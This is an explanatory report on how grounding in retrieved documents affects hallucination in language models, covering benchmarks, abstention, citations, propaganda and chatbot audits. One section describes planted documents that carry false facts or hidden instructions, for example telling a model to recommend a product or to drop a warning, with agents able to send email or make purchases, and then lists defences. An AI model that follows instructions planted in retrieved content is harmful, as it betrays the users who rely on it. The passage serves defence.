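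Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, tried to train models not to make such additions. Checking a summary is slow and expensive, so they used a task that a program can check instantly. The model received a list of random names and had to return the first few that began with a certain letter. Any name not on the list counted as a hallucination. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter models Orca and Vicuna kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time.

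SynTra, a method from Jones and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a string of numbers that the system adds to the end of the model's standing instructions. The training also aims to preserve the model's usual behaviour on ordinary questions. Jones and colleagues tested SynTra on realistic tasks in which the context held everything the model needed. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses, counting a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support.

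| Task | Orca before | Orca after | Vicuna before | Vicuna after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from ten search results | 12.2% | 10.5% | 26.2% | 24.6% |
| Summarising a meeting | 18.1% | 15.8% | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| Writing a clinical report from a consultation | 47.0% | 28.6% | 50.2% | 42.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 33.4% |

Most of the improvement was in clinical reports. Practice with lists of names surprisingly helped there, but Orca still added something unsupported to more than a quarter of the reports. Training all of Orca's weights on the same data raised its average to 31.5%, perhaps because it learned quirks of the names task.

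One alternative is to check each sentence after the model writes it, but automatic checkers can have the same fault as the model. Sun, Bai and Dredze asked GPT-4o to compare answers with a reference answer, without judging whether either was true. In one case, the source passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The model repeated the passage's claims, which matched the reference answer of "yes", but GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. After correcting for chance, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, while people's agreement with each other was 0.90. The sample had only 50 answers, but it suggests that checkers will be least reliable when a source contradicts what models would otherwise say, which is when they are most needed.

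### Distracting text, length and position

Real prompts often contain the right passage along with several others. Lee and colleagues measured how this extra text affects grounding, using a strict definition that penalises both omissions and additions. Passages on similar topics that did not answer the question lowered scores by an average of 10.7 points across 25 models, compared with 4.7 points when annotators altered facts in the relevant passages. The extra passages' length mattered less than how distracting they were. Even without distractors, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored only 65.7 out of 100.

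Fouilhé and colleagues tested length and position more directly by inserting text between a false statement about a capital and the question. When the text consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, the false statement influenced Pythia models less as the text grew longer, which fits Lee's finding about distraction. Strangely, 128 tokens of a paragraph about plant cells had the opposite effect on Pythia 2.8B, which followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29% with no inserted text.

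The same amount of plant biology made some newer models more likely to follow the statement but others less likely, with drops of up to 28 points among Qwen3 models and 39 points among Ministral-3 models. Moving the statement within the context could also change results by tens of points, so the position of a fact still affects some models from 2025. However, these models had at most 32 billion parameters and the inserted text never exceeded 1,024 tokens, so the experiment is poor evidence about how leading models handle a fact in the middle of a very long document.

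Until a developer has tested a particular model, the safest approach is to supply fewer, more relevant passages, as the reranking step in many retrieval systems does. Repeating the key passage may also help.

### Citations that do not reflect use

A citation can be wrong because the cited page does not support the claim, or because the model produced the claim without using the page, even though the page supports it.

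Dassen and colleagues measured unsupported citations by having two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with one citation in each sentence. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the sentence. The model with 3 billion parameters got 93 of 301 citations wrong (31%), and the one with 8 billion got 107 of 572 wrong (19%). A sentence with a wrong citation may still be true. In their example, the model states a correct fact from document 1 but cites document 2, which conflicts with it. A reader who checks the citation would wrongly conclude that the model had made the fact up.

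A sentence-level checker can catch such errors by comparing each sentence with the document it cites, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model used the document. About a quarter of the sentences that Stolfo collected from Pythia 12B were supported by both the supplied documents and the pretraining data, so they could have come from either.

To find out, researchers have to change the document. Altering a fact is one way, and LUMINA's random documents give a finer measure. Suppose a model writes "Tromsø" with probability 0.97 when it has the cited biography. If the probability drops to 0.03 with a random document, the biography made the difference. If it only drops to 0.95, the model would almost certainly have written "Tromsø" anyway. (These figures are invented, and Yeh and colleagues designed their measure to detect hallucinations, not to audit citations.)

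Even then, a small change does not prove that the model did not use the biography, since the model may have used the biography and also learned the answer in training. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* found that relevant documents often leave a model's internal state largely unchanged and mainly reinforce what it has already learned.

If a chatbot answers from its weights and cites a page that supports the answer, this hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm a birthplace. But the answer can become wrong when the page changes. If a hospital lowers a recommended dose, the chatbot may keep giving the old dose while citing the new guideline. The hospital can test for this in advance by changing the dose in a trial copy of the guideline and checking that the chatbot's answer changes too.

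## What happens when the sources are missing, wrong or planted

A chatbot that reports every page correctly can still give a patient the wrong drug dose if the search returns pages that discuss the drug but leave out the dose, a guideline that the hospital has since replaced, or a page written to mislead. Passages that lack the answer can do more harm than no passages, because they lead models to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

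### When the context is sufficient

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. They call a context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The answer must be of the right kind, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace, but it need not be true.

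Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the "Page Not Found" error, which asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the error its code. A passage that names CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that the error appears when a page has moved, or when the user has mistyped its address, is relevant but insufficient. (The story about the room is a popular myth, so here the sufficient passage leads to a false answer.)

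Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context also states that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

A program can apply the definition while a system is in use because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-and-context pairs by hand. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels. Searching the context for the correct answer matched 81%, but a system in use doesn't have that answer.

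Insufficient context was common. In Musique, a standard set of questions that take two to four steps to answer, 55.4% of the questions came with passages that did not contain enough information to answer them.

### How extra passages reduce abstention

Joren and colleagues compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
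|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Developers would want part of this fall, since the passages answered many of the questions. But models also became more likely to answer when the passages didn't contain enough information. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The questions behind the second figure were probably harder, because searches are more likely to fail on hard questions, so the passages may not account for the whole difference.

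Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions asked about the future, some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some were too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced how often the models correctly abstained on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

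More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, so the harm depends heavily on the model. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more often, its accuracy stopped rising after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. Models abstained more reliably when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer.

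Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all makes a model more confident. Another possible reason, from Kalai and colleagues, is that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails. Both may be true, and neither group ran an experiment that would separate them.

### Distracting passages

Models decline to answer more often when the passages are obviously off topic. For each legal question, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the supporting passage and everything else on its topic from the collection, then gave models ten of the remaining passages. The models declined 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74 to 77% of the time when one of three search methods, including BM25, had picked related ones.

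*The Distracting Effect* (2025) supports earlier research showing that irrelevant passages from strong search methods mislead models more than those from weak ones. A better search engine can therefore do more harm when it retrieves an irrelevant passage. The paper also cites work in which distracting passages lowered the quality of answers and random ones did not.

Even random text could mislead older models. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) found in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that a random passage sharply reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on all five of their question sets. Even Google's top result lowered accuracy on two of the sets, which consist of questions that no single page is likely to answer, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros. In a separate example, the model correctly named the actor who plays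 Jason in the television series *General Hospital* without a search, but got it wrong after the search returned a page about an actor whose first name is Jason.

### How much a failed search can cost

A fairly small share of failed searches can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It has sufficient context for 850 of them and gets 5% of those wrong. It lacks sufficient context for the other 150 and gets half of those wrong. The table shows two ways to improve the system.

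| | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.5 | 75 | 11.8% |
| Misreads sources half as often | 21.25 | 75 | 9.6% |
| Abstains more, so only a tenth of the 150 are wrong | 42.5 | 15 | 5.8% |

Only 15% of the questions lack sufficient context, but they account for 64% of the original system's errors, so improving when the system abstains helps far more here than improving how it reads the context.

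A model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would also withhold correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Often the model had already learned the answer in training. Sometimes the passage supplied one missing step or cleared up an ambiguity, or the answer was easy to guess, as with yes/no questions.

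Their method combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and abstains when the combined score is below a threshold the developer chooses. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. Gemma was wrong so often on Musique that adding the sufficiency label made no difference.

### Training with unhelpful passages

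Another remedy is to include bad passages in a model's training. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 1,000 questions, each with either the best search result, a low-ranked one or a random passage. When they tested it with random passages, it did as well as a model trained without retrieval. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) also trained models to ignore unhelpful documents and to quote the relevant passage word for word in their answers. This improved results on medical and general questions and on a programming task.

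Yoran's training teaches a model to ignore a bad passage and still answer, which works if the fact is in the model's weights. It would not help a chatbot that answers questions about a company's leave policy, because the weights don't contain that policy. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) warns that models trained to answer despite bad passages may become less faithful to their sources or fail to signal uncertainty. Its method uses a small separate program to detect distracting passages before the main model starts, so the system can stop early and avoid the computation needed to generate an answer.

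In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly to abstain, as part of a system for answering questions about a Samsung television manual. For 100 training questions, they replaced the correct passage with a random one and had the model write a reply that named what it could not find, such as how to select Dynamic mode. Three annotators then judged answers to 100 test questions. Good answers, including appropriate refusals, rose from 82 to 91, while hallucinations fell only from 7 to 6. The test was too small to show much about hallucination. Random passages are also the easy case, as the legal test showed, so training on related passages that lack the answer might help more.

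Joren and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. Their models often gave more correct answers after training on examples that included "I don't know", but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

### Outdated, satirical and machine-written pages

None of these methods is designed to catch a page that gives a clear but false answer. Such a page counts as sufficient context, and a model that follows its sources will repeat the error.

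Some pages were accurate when published but are now out of date. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that chatbots struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope. A year later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found similar errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the country, so an accurate page about English rules may still mislead someone in Scotland.

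Other pages are satire or only look like journalism. TechStory describes research in which chatbots often could not tell satire from real news. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, flagged 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages. These sites use generic names such as "iBusiness Day" to pass as real outlets.

A developer can reduce these problems by choosing the sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Giving the models evidence that people had selected showed promise. Open web search is less dependable. *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, by Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani, reports that web search generally helped a model detect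 false statements, but that the results depended critically on search quality.

### Before and after a fact check

In February 2026 Full Fact began a trial that shows how language models answer before and after a reliable source becomes available. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again after publication.

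Its analysis of the first five months, published in August 2026, lists 39 major errors, 33 from before the fact check appeared and six from after. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, but gave correct answers once the fact check was online. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models kept repeating the error.

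Corrections could also introduce new mistakes. Grok first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but generated the false claim that he was not the mayor.

One error came from unreliable sources. A Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

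The pattern suggests that many of the errors came from a lack of good sources, but the trial was not a controlled experiment. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact does not report how many answers were correct, so the error rate is unknown. Many of the claims also concerned pictures and videos, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image files. It also objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel, not the ordinary ChatGPT.

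Google made a similar objection about the channel and added that the Gemini models were out of date. It said the same claims "were consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were probably already online, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the day a false claim first spread.

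### How planted material affects an answer

Anyone who can add documents to a collection can influence the answers a system bases on it. Any employee with permission to edit a company's private files might be able to do this, and anyone with a website can influence a chatbot that searches the web.

The simplest method is to plant a false statement. In the earlier example of the imaginary chemist Marta Solberg, the system gave her birthplace correctly as "Tromsø" with a probability of 66% and wrongly as "Oslo" with 19%. Suppose someone adds a page that says she was born in Oslo, and it scores as highly in the search as her biography. If the model would answer "Oslo" 95% of the time from that page alone, the overall probability of "Oslo" rises to 49% and "Tromsø" falls to 40%, even though the system still has her biography.

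The effect can be even stronger when nothing in the context contradicts the false statement, as in Jeripity Venkata's trivia test. On the web, a planted page usually appears alongside accurate ones, so its effect should be smaller.

A planted document can also contain instructions. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow an instruction in a page as if the user had given it, such as to recommend a certain product or leave out a warning. The danger is greater for an agent that can send email or make purchases, because the result may be an action instead of a false sentence.

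Developers can limit who may edit a collection, record where each passage came from, and require the user's approval before an agent acts on something it has read. They can also screen the passages. *Sieve and Sage* mentions a 2024 method that uses a small program to detect passages with altered facts before the model answers. A system could also require several sources to agree, but this fails if one author controls all of them.

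### Propaganda and chatbots

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the pro-Russian propaganda network Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles for each claim. NewsGuard says this has infected AI models.

NewsGuard regularly tests ten chatbots on false claims about the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that they repeated these claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard connects the rise to live web search. However, developers also made chatbots less likely to decline to answer, and The Decoder reports that refusals fell to zero over the year, so some of the new false answers may have replaced refusals. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes also made chatbots more accurate on some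 prompts.

The results also vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25% for July, down from 40% in June, and suggests that June had more breaking news for which fact checks did not yet exist. A swing of 15 points in one month makes a comparison between two Augusts less convincing. Some observers also object that NewsGuard designs some of its prompts to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that real users ask leading questions, and that some want help spreading false claims.

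A joint test with the American broadcaster NPR in July 2026 was more reassuring. Six chatbots with web access debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used 30 questions about 15 stories. Half were neutral and half assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

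NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines, and counted a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the two cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. Google called the questions "rare" and argued that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

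Some answers did contain a warning, but not where most readers would see it. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine, which had published no such report. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

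Neither test shows how much the planted pages changed the answers, since nobody ran the same questions with those pages removed. NPR did find that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. The sites may have misled it, or it may have had little else to cite on those subjects. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propaganda should therefore have the most effect on subjects that few reliable outlets cover, and in the first days after an event.

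## How much grounding reduces hallucination in tests and in use

Grounding can fail at any point from the search to the final sentence, so its overall effect has to be measured. In comparisons of the same model with and without web search, searching has usually reduced the hallucination rate, by from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. In a few cases the rate stayed level or rose slightly. Audits of chatbots in everyday use show how often they still fail, but most cannot show how much grounding affects that rate.

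### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, researchers ask the same model the same questions with and without external knowledge and change nothing else. Even then, the result depends on what they count.

Tests of grounding may count hallucinated claims or whole answers that contain at least one. Suppose 3.7% of the claims in a model's biographies are hallucinated, and search lowers this to 1.0%, a fall of 73%. If each biography makes 30 claims and the errors are independent, the share of biographies with at least one error falls from 68% to 26%, a fall of 62%.

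Abstentions matter even more. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions with and without documents.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 45 | 15 | 40 | 15% | 25% |
| With documents | 76 | 19 | 5 | 19% | 20% |

A developer could truthfully report either that the documents cut the error rate by a fifth or that they raised it by more than a quarter. The case is realistic because models abstain less when they have passages to work from.

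A human baseline helps too, because people also write things their sources do not support, as the BBC journalist in the study by Maynez and colleagues did. A test so strict that no careful professional could pass it would be little help in deciding whether to use a model.

### Short questions with answers on the web

Search seems to help most with questions that have one short answer. GPT-5 got 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong in the test by Kalai and colleagues. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search got 95.1% right, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong, about a ninth of the earlier figure. The two tests may have used different settings, so reasoning could account for some of the improvement. Little room for improvement remains, because an estimated 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

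SimpleQA probably overstates how much grounding helps with ordinary questions, because of how OpenAI built it. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the question writers browsed the web for material. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and it had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The test therefore favors questions that are hard for a model to answer from its weights and that have answers on the web, and many real questions have neither property.

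### Long answers with browsing on and off

Longer answers give a model more chances to make errors. OpenAI charted the hallucination rates of several of its 2025 reasoning models on three tests that require long answers, with browsing on, and published a second chart for the same tests with browsing off. Two of the tests come from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular things. The third, FActScore, asks for biographies.

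| Test | GPT-5-thinking, off → on | o3, off → on | o4-mini, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.1% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing reduced hallucination most in biographies, which are full of arbitrary facts, and nearly erased the gap between the two older models there. It helped less with explanations of concepts, which rely more on widely repeated knowledge. On those, o4-mini's hallucination rate rose slightly with browsing.

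How many percentage points search takes off a model's hallucination rate depends heavily on how often the model hallucinated without it. On biographies, the rate fell by 33 points for o4-mini and by under 3 for GPT-5-thinking, but the relative reductions were similar across the three models (86%, 76% and 73%). A claim such as "search removes 30 points of hallucination" therefore goes out of date quickly.

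A better model can also reduce errors more than a search tool does. GPT-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors in biographies than o3 or o4-mini did with it. Browsing improved GPT-5-thinking as well, but comparing an old chatbot without search to a new one with it proves very little about grounding, because the model has changed too.

These are a developer's own figures, and the charts leave out how long the answers were and how often the models declined to answer. A model that makes fewer and safer claims when it browses would get a lower hallucination rate for that reason alone. The subjects are also fairly easy. Fan and colleagues point out that tests of this kind tend to use topics covered extensively on the web, and they cite research that found more hallucination about people and things with no Wikipedia page.

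### Harder questions, with citations

HalluHard is a test designed to stay hard even when models can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with over 1,000. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 audit of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues.

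After the model's first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A third model then acts as judge, in four stages:

1. It extracts individual claims from the answers, each with its citation.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, and can open web pages and PDFs in full.
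3. It narrows what it found to the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as hallucinated even though the paper is real.

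Programmers seldom cite sources, so for coding the judge instead reads each response as a whole. It marks the response as hallucinated if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function.

Fan and colleagues tested two models from late 2025 with and without web search. They used 100 opening questions from each of the three citation fields, with up to 1,500 claims per field, and all 200 coding questions, which gave 600 responses.

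| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The average is hard to interpret, though, because it combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole responses in the fourth, coding. Without coding, the rate falls from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking, so the effect of search differs even more between the two models.

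Two postgraduates checked the claims in ten research answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references but only 88% of content, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. Errors at this rate make small differences unreliable, but they would normally hide part of a large difference rather than create one. If the judge wrongly failed 12% of good claims and wrongly passed 12% of bad ones, the true rates for Opus 4.5 on research questions would be about 95% and 23%, further apart than the measured 84% and 30%. This assumes that the judge is equally error-prone with and without search, which nobody has checked.

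Without search, GPT-5-thinking averages a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, compared with 1 to 4% in OpenAI's tests on LongFact and FActScore. HalluHard's questions are harder, and they also require exact citations, which are difficult for a model to produce from memory. A correct medical claim counts as hallucinated if the model cites a guideline inaccurately to support it. The 64.8% rate therefore does not mean that 64.8% of the claims were false, and search lowers the rate partly by improving citations.

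### Real references that do not support the claim

With separate figures for references and content, readers can see which improved. The next table sorts the claims about research questions into those with a faulty reference, those with a sound reference that does not support them, and those that pass. The second row is the total number of failures minus the reference failures.

| Research questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
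|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Sound reference, claim unsupported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Claim supported | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 both almost stopped inventing references once they could search. But the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a real source which did not support them hardly changed. Counting only the claims that cited a real source, 66% were unsupported by that source without search and 49% with it. For Opus 4.5, that rate fell from 74% to 24%.

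Fan and colleagues suggest that file formats are part of the explanation. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias and similar pages, which it could read in full. GPT may therefore have lost points because it chose more authoritative sources and then filled in details it could not see. If so, better software for opening documents would help a good deal, and some of the difference between the two models is unrelated to how carefully they read.

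The mistakes that remain are slow to find. Some briefs, for example, cite real court cases for points the cases do not support. HalluHard's human checkers needed about five minutes per claim.

### Where search made little difference

In two of the eight comparisons, the model did slightly worse with search. These were GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and Opus 4.5 on coding. Both differences could be due to chance. With 600 coding responses in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points, and with 1,500 legal claims, a gap of up to about 3.5 points. The actual limits are higher because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Search seems to have had no measurable effect in these two cases.

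A plausible cause of the legal result is that the rules are easy to find but hard to apply. For example, one question asks whether a court can admit a witness's testimony that a mechanic on trial for assault said, the night before the crime, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The rule on such statements is in every textbook. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its legal claims, and at the highest setting it hallucinated 25.7%, a much bigger change than search produced. Opus 4.5's legal rate stayed at about 45% whatever the reasoning effort, but fell to 33.0% with search. A single explanation of why models hallucinate in law evidently does not cover both models.

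Hallucination also rose from one turn to the next in the three fields with citations, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, much like snowballing. The rise could also come from follow-up questions requiring finer detail. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. Most tests of grounding use a single question, so they miss both effects.

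Another experiment suggests that search has the most to offer on real but obscure subjects. The team wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline when the subject was invented, and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. We would expect this from Anthropic's circuit study if a faintly familiar name is enough to suppress a refusal. Search can help with obscure real subjects because a source may well exist, such as a local gallery's page about a painting. When the subject is invented, there is no such page to find, so the model needs to abstain.

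### Why the figures differ so much

The comparisons below all involve web search, but they count different things. The last row comes from the study by Xie and colleagues, in which half of the questions had no answer.

| Test | Models | What counts as a failure | Without search | With search | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | A wrong short answer | 44% | At most 4.9% | −89% or more |
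| FActScore | GPT-5-thinking | A hallucinated claim in a biography | 3.7% | 1.0% | −73% |
| LongFact, concepts | GPT-5-thinking | A hallucinated claim in an explanation | 1.1% | 0.7% | −36% |
| HalluHard, medical | Opus 4.5 | A claim its citation does not support | 85.6% | 29.2% | −66% |
| HalluHard, medical | GPT-5.2-thinking | A claim its citation does not support | 74.0% | 48.8% | −34% |
| HalluHard, legal | GPT-5.2-thinking | A claim its citation does not support | 33.5% | 35.6% | +6% |
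| Unanswerable questions | Nine models | Failing to abstain correctly | 45.3% | 52.3% | +15% |

Most of the variation is what we would expect given the causes of hallucination. Search does best where the model lacks facts, as in SimpleQA and the biographies, and worst where there is no answer to find.

The percentages also depend on what each benchmark counts as a failure. LongFact and FActScore do not require the model to name a source, whereas HalluHard penalises true statements with bad citations. HalluHard can also pass a false statement if the model accurately reports a mistaken page, because Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding and treat retrieval errors as a separate problem. A hospital would need to know about both kinds of failure, and none of these percentages covers both.

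All the models tested both with and without search date from 2025. Later models abstain far more often on AA-Omniscience, so absolute error rates have probably fallen. It is harder to guess whether search still removes the same proportion of errors, because a model that already abstains when its confidence is low makes fewer errors for search to remove. The main benefit of search may then be that the model can answer more questions.

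### Audits of chatbots in use

An audit tests a product as people use it, including any search, prompts and filters the company has added. This makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret, because when an answer is wrong, an outsider usually cannot see which pages the system retrieved or what the model would have written without them.

Companies also dispute the choice of questions. After one study used SimpleQA to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, a Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the study used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark is old and full of errors, and that it does not reflect what people search for. The complaint about errors is overstated if the 3% estimate is right. An AI grader is also less of a worry when it compares one name or date with another than when it judges a page of prose. The last objection is strong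 because SimpleQA uses questions selected for tripping up older models. Its results therefore cannot give an error rate for everyday searches, although they can still show whether a product improves from one version to the next.

Full Fact tested chatbots on questions closer to what British users might ask. Its first benchmark report, in 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources, and in one case a chatbot abandoned a previously coherent answer.

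Asking the same questions every day for ten weeks reveals problems that a single test would miss, because a chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly another. The random choice of tokens contributes to this instability, and search may add to it because the results change from day to day, but the audit does not separate the two effects. Since the roughly 1,500 answers per chatbot all respond to the same 22 questions, the audit is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than about how often they make them.

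News is a harder case. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested six models with search tools, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. The questions came from BBC News reports in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. For an answer to be correct, the question must be free of false details such as a mistaken name, the search must return a document with the necessary facts, and the model must be able to extract them. Extraction is difficult if the model had little training in the document's language, so a figure for English may be a poor guide to Hindi. Small failure rates also compound. If each of the three conditions were met 95% of the time, independently of the others, 86% of the answers would be correct, and at 90% each, only 73% would be.

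| Audit | Sample | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, first report | 22 questions, daily for ten weeks | Five criteria, marked by hand | None without search |
| Full Fact, fact-check trial | Claims checked over five months | Major errors | Before and after a fact check appeared |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions about 15 false stories | Whether the answer debunked the story | Ordinary search engines |
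| *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* | Questions from two weeks of BBC News, six languages | Correct answers about recent news | None without search |

A comparison without search would be odd for very recent news, because a model cannot have learned in training what happened yesterday. Without search, it can only decline or guess. Search therefore accounts for nearly all of its correct answers about that news, and for nearly all of the wrong ones too if the model would otherwise have declined. Whether search is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. One error in seven may be acceptable to someone curious about a football result but not to an editor who has to publish a correction.

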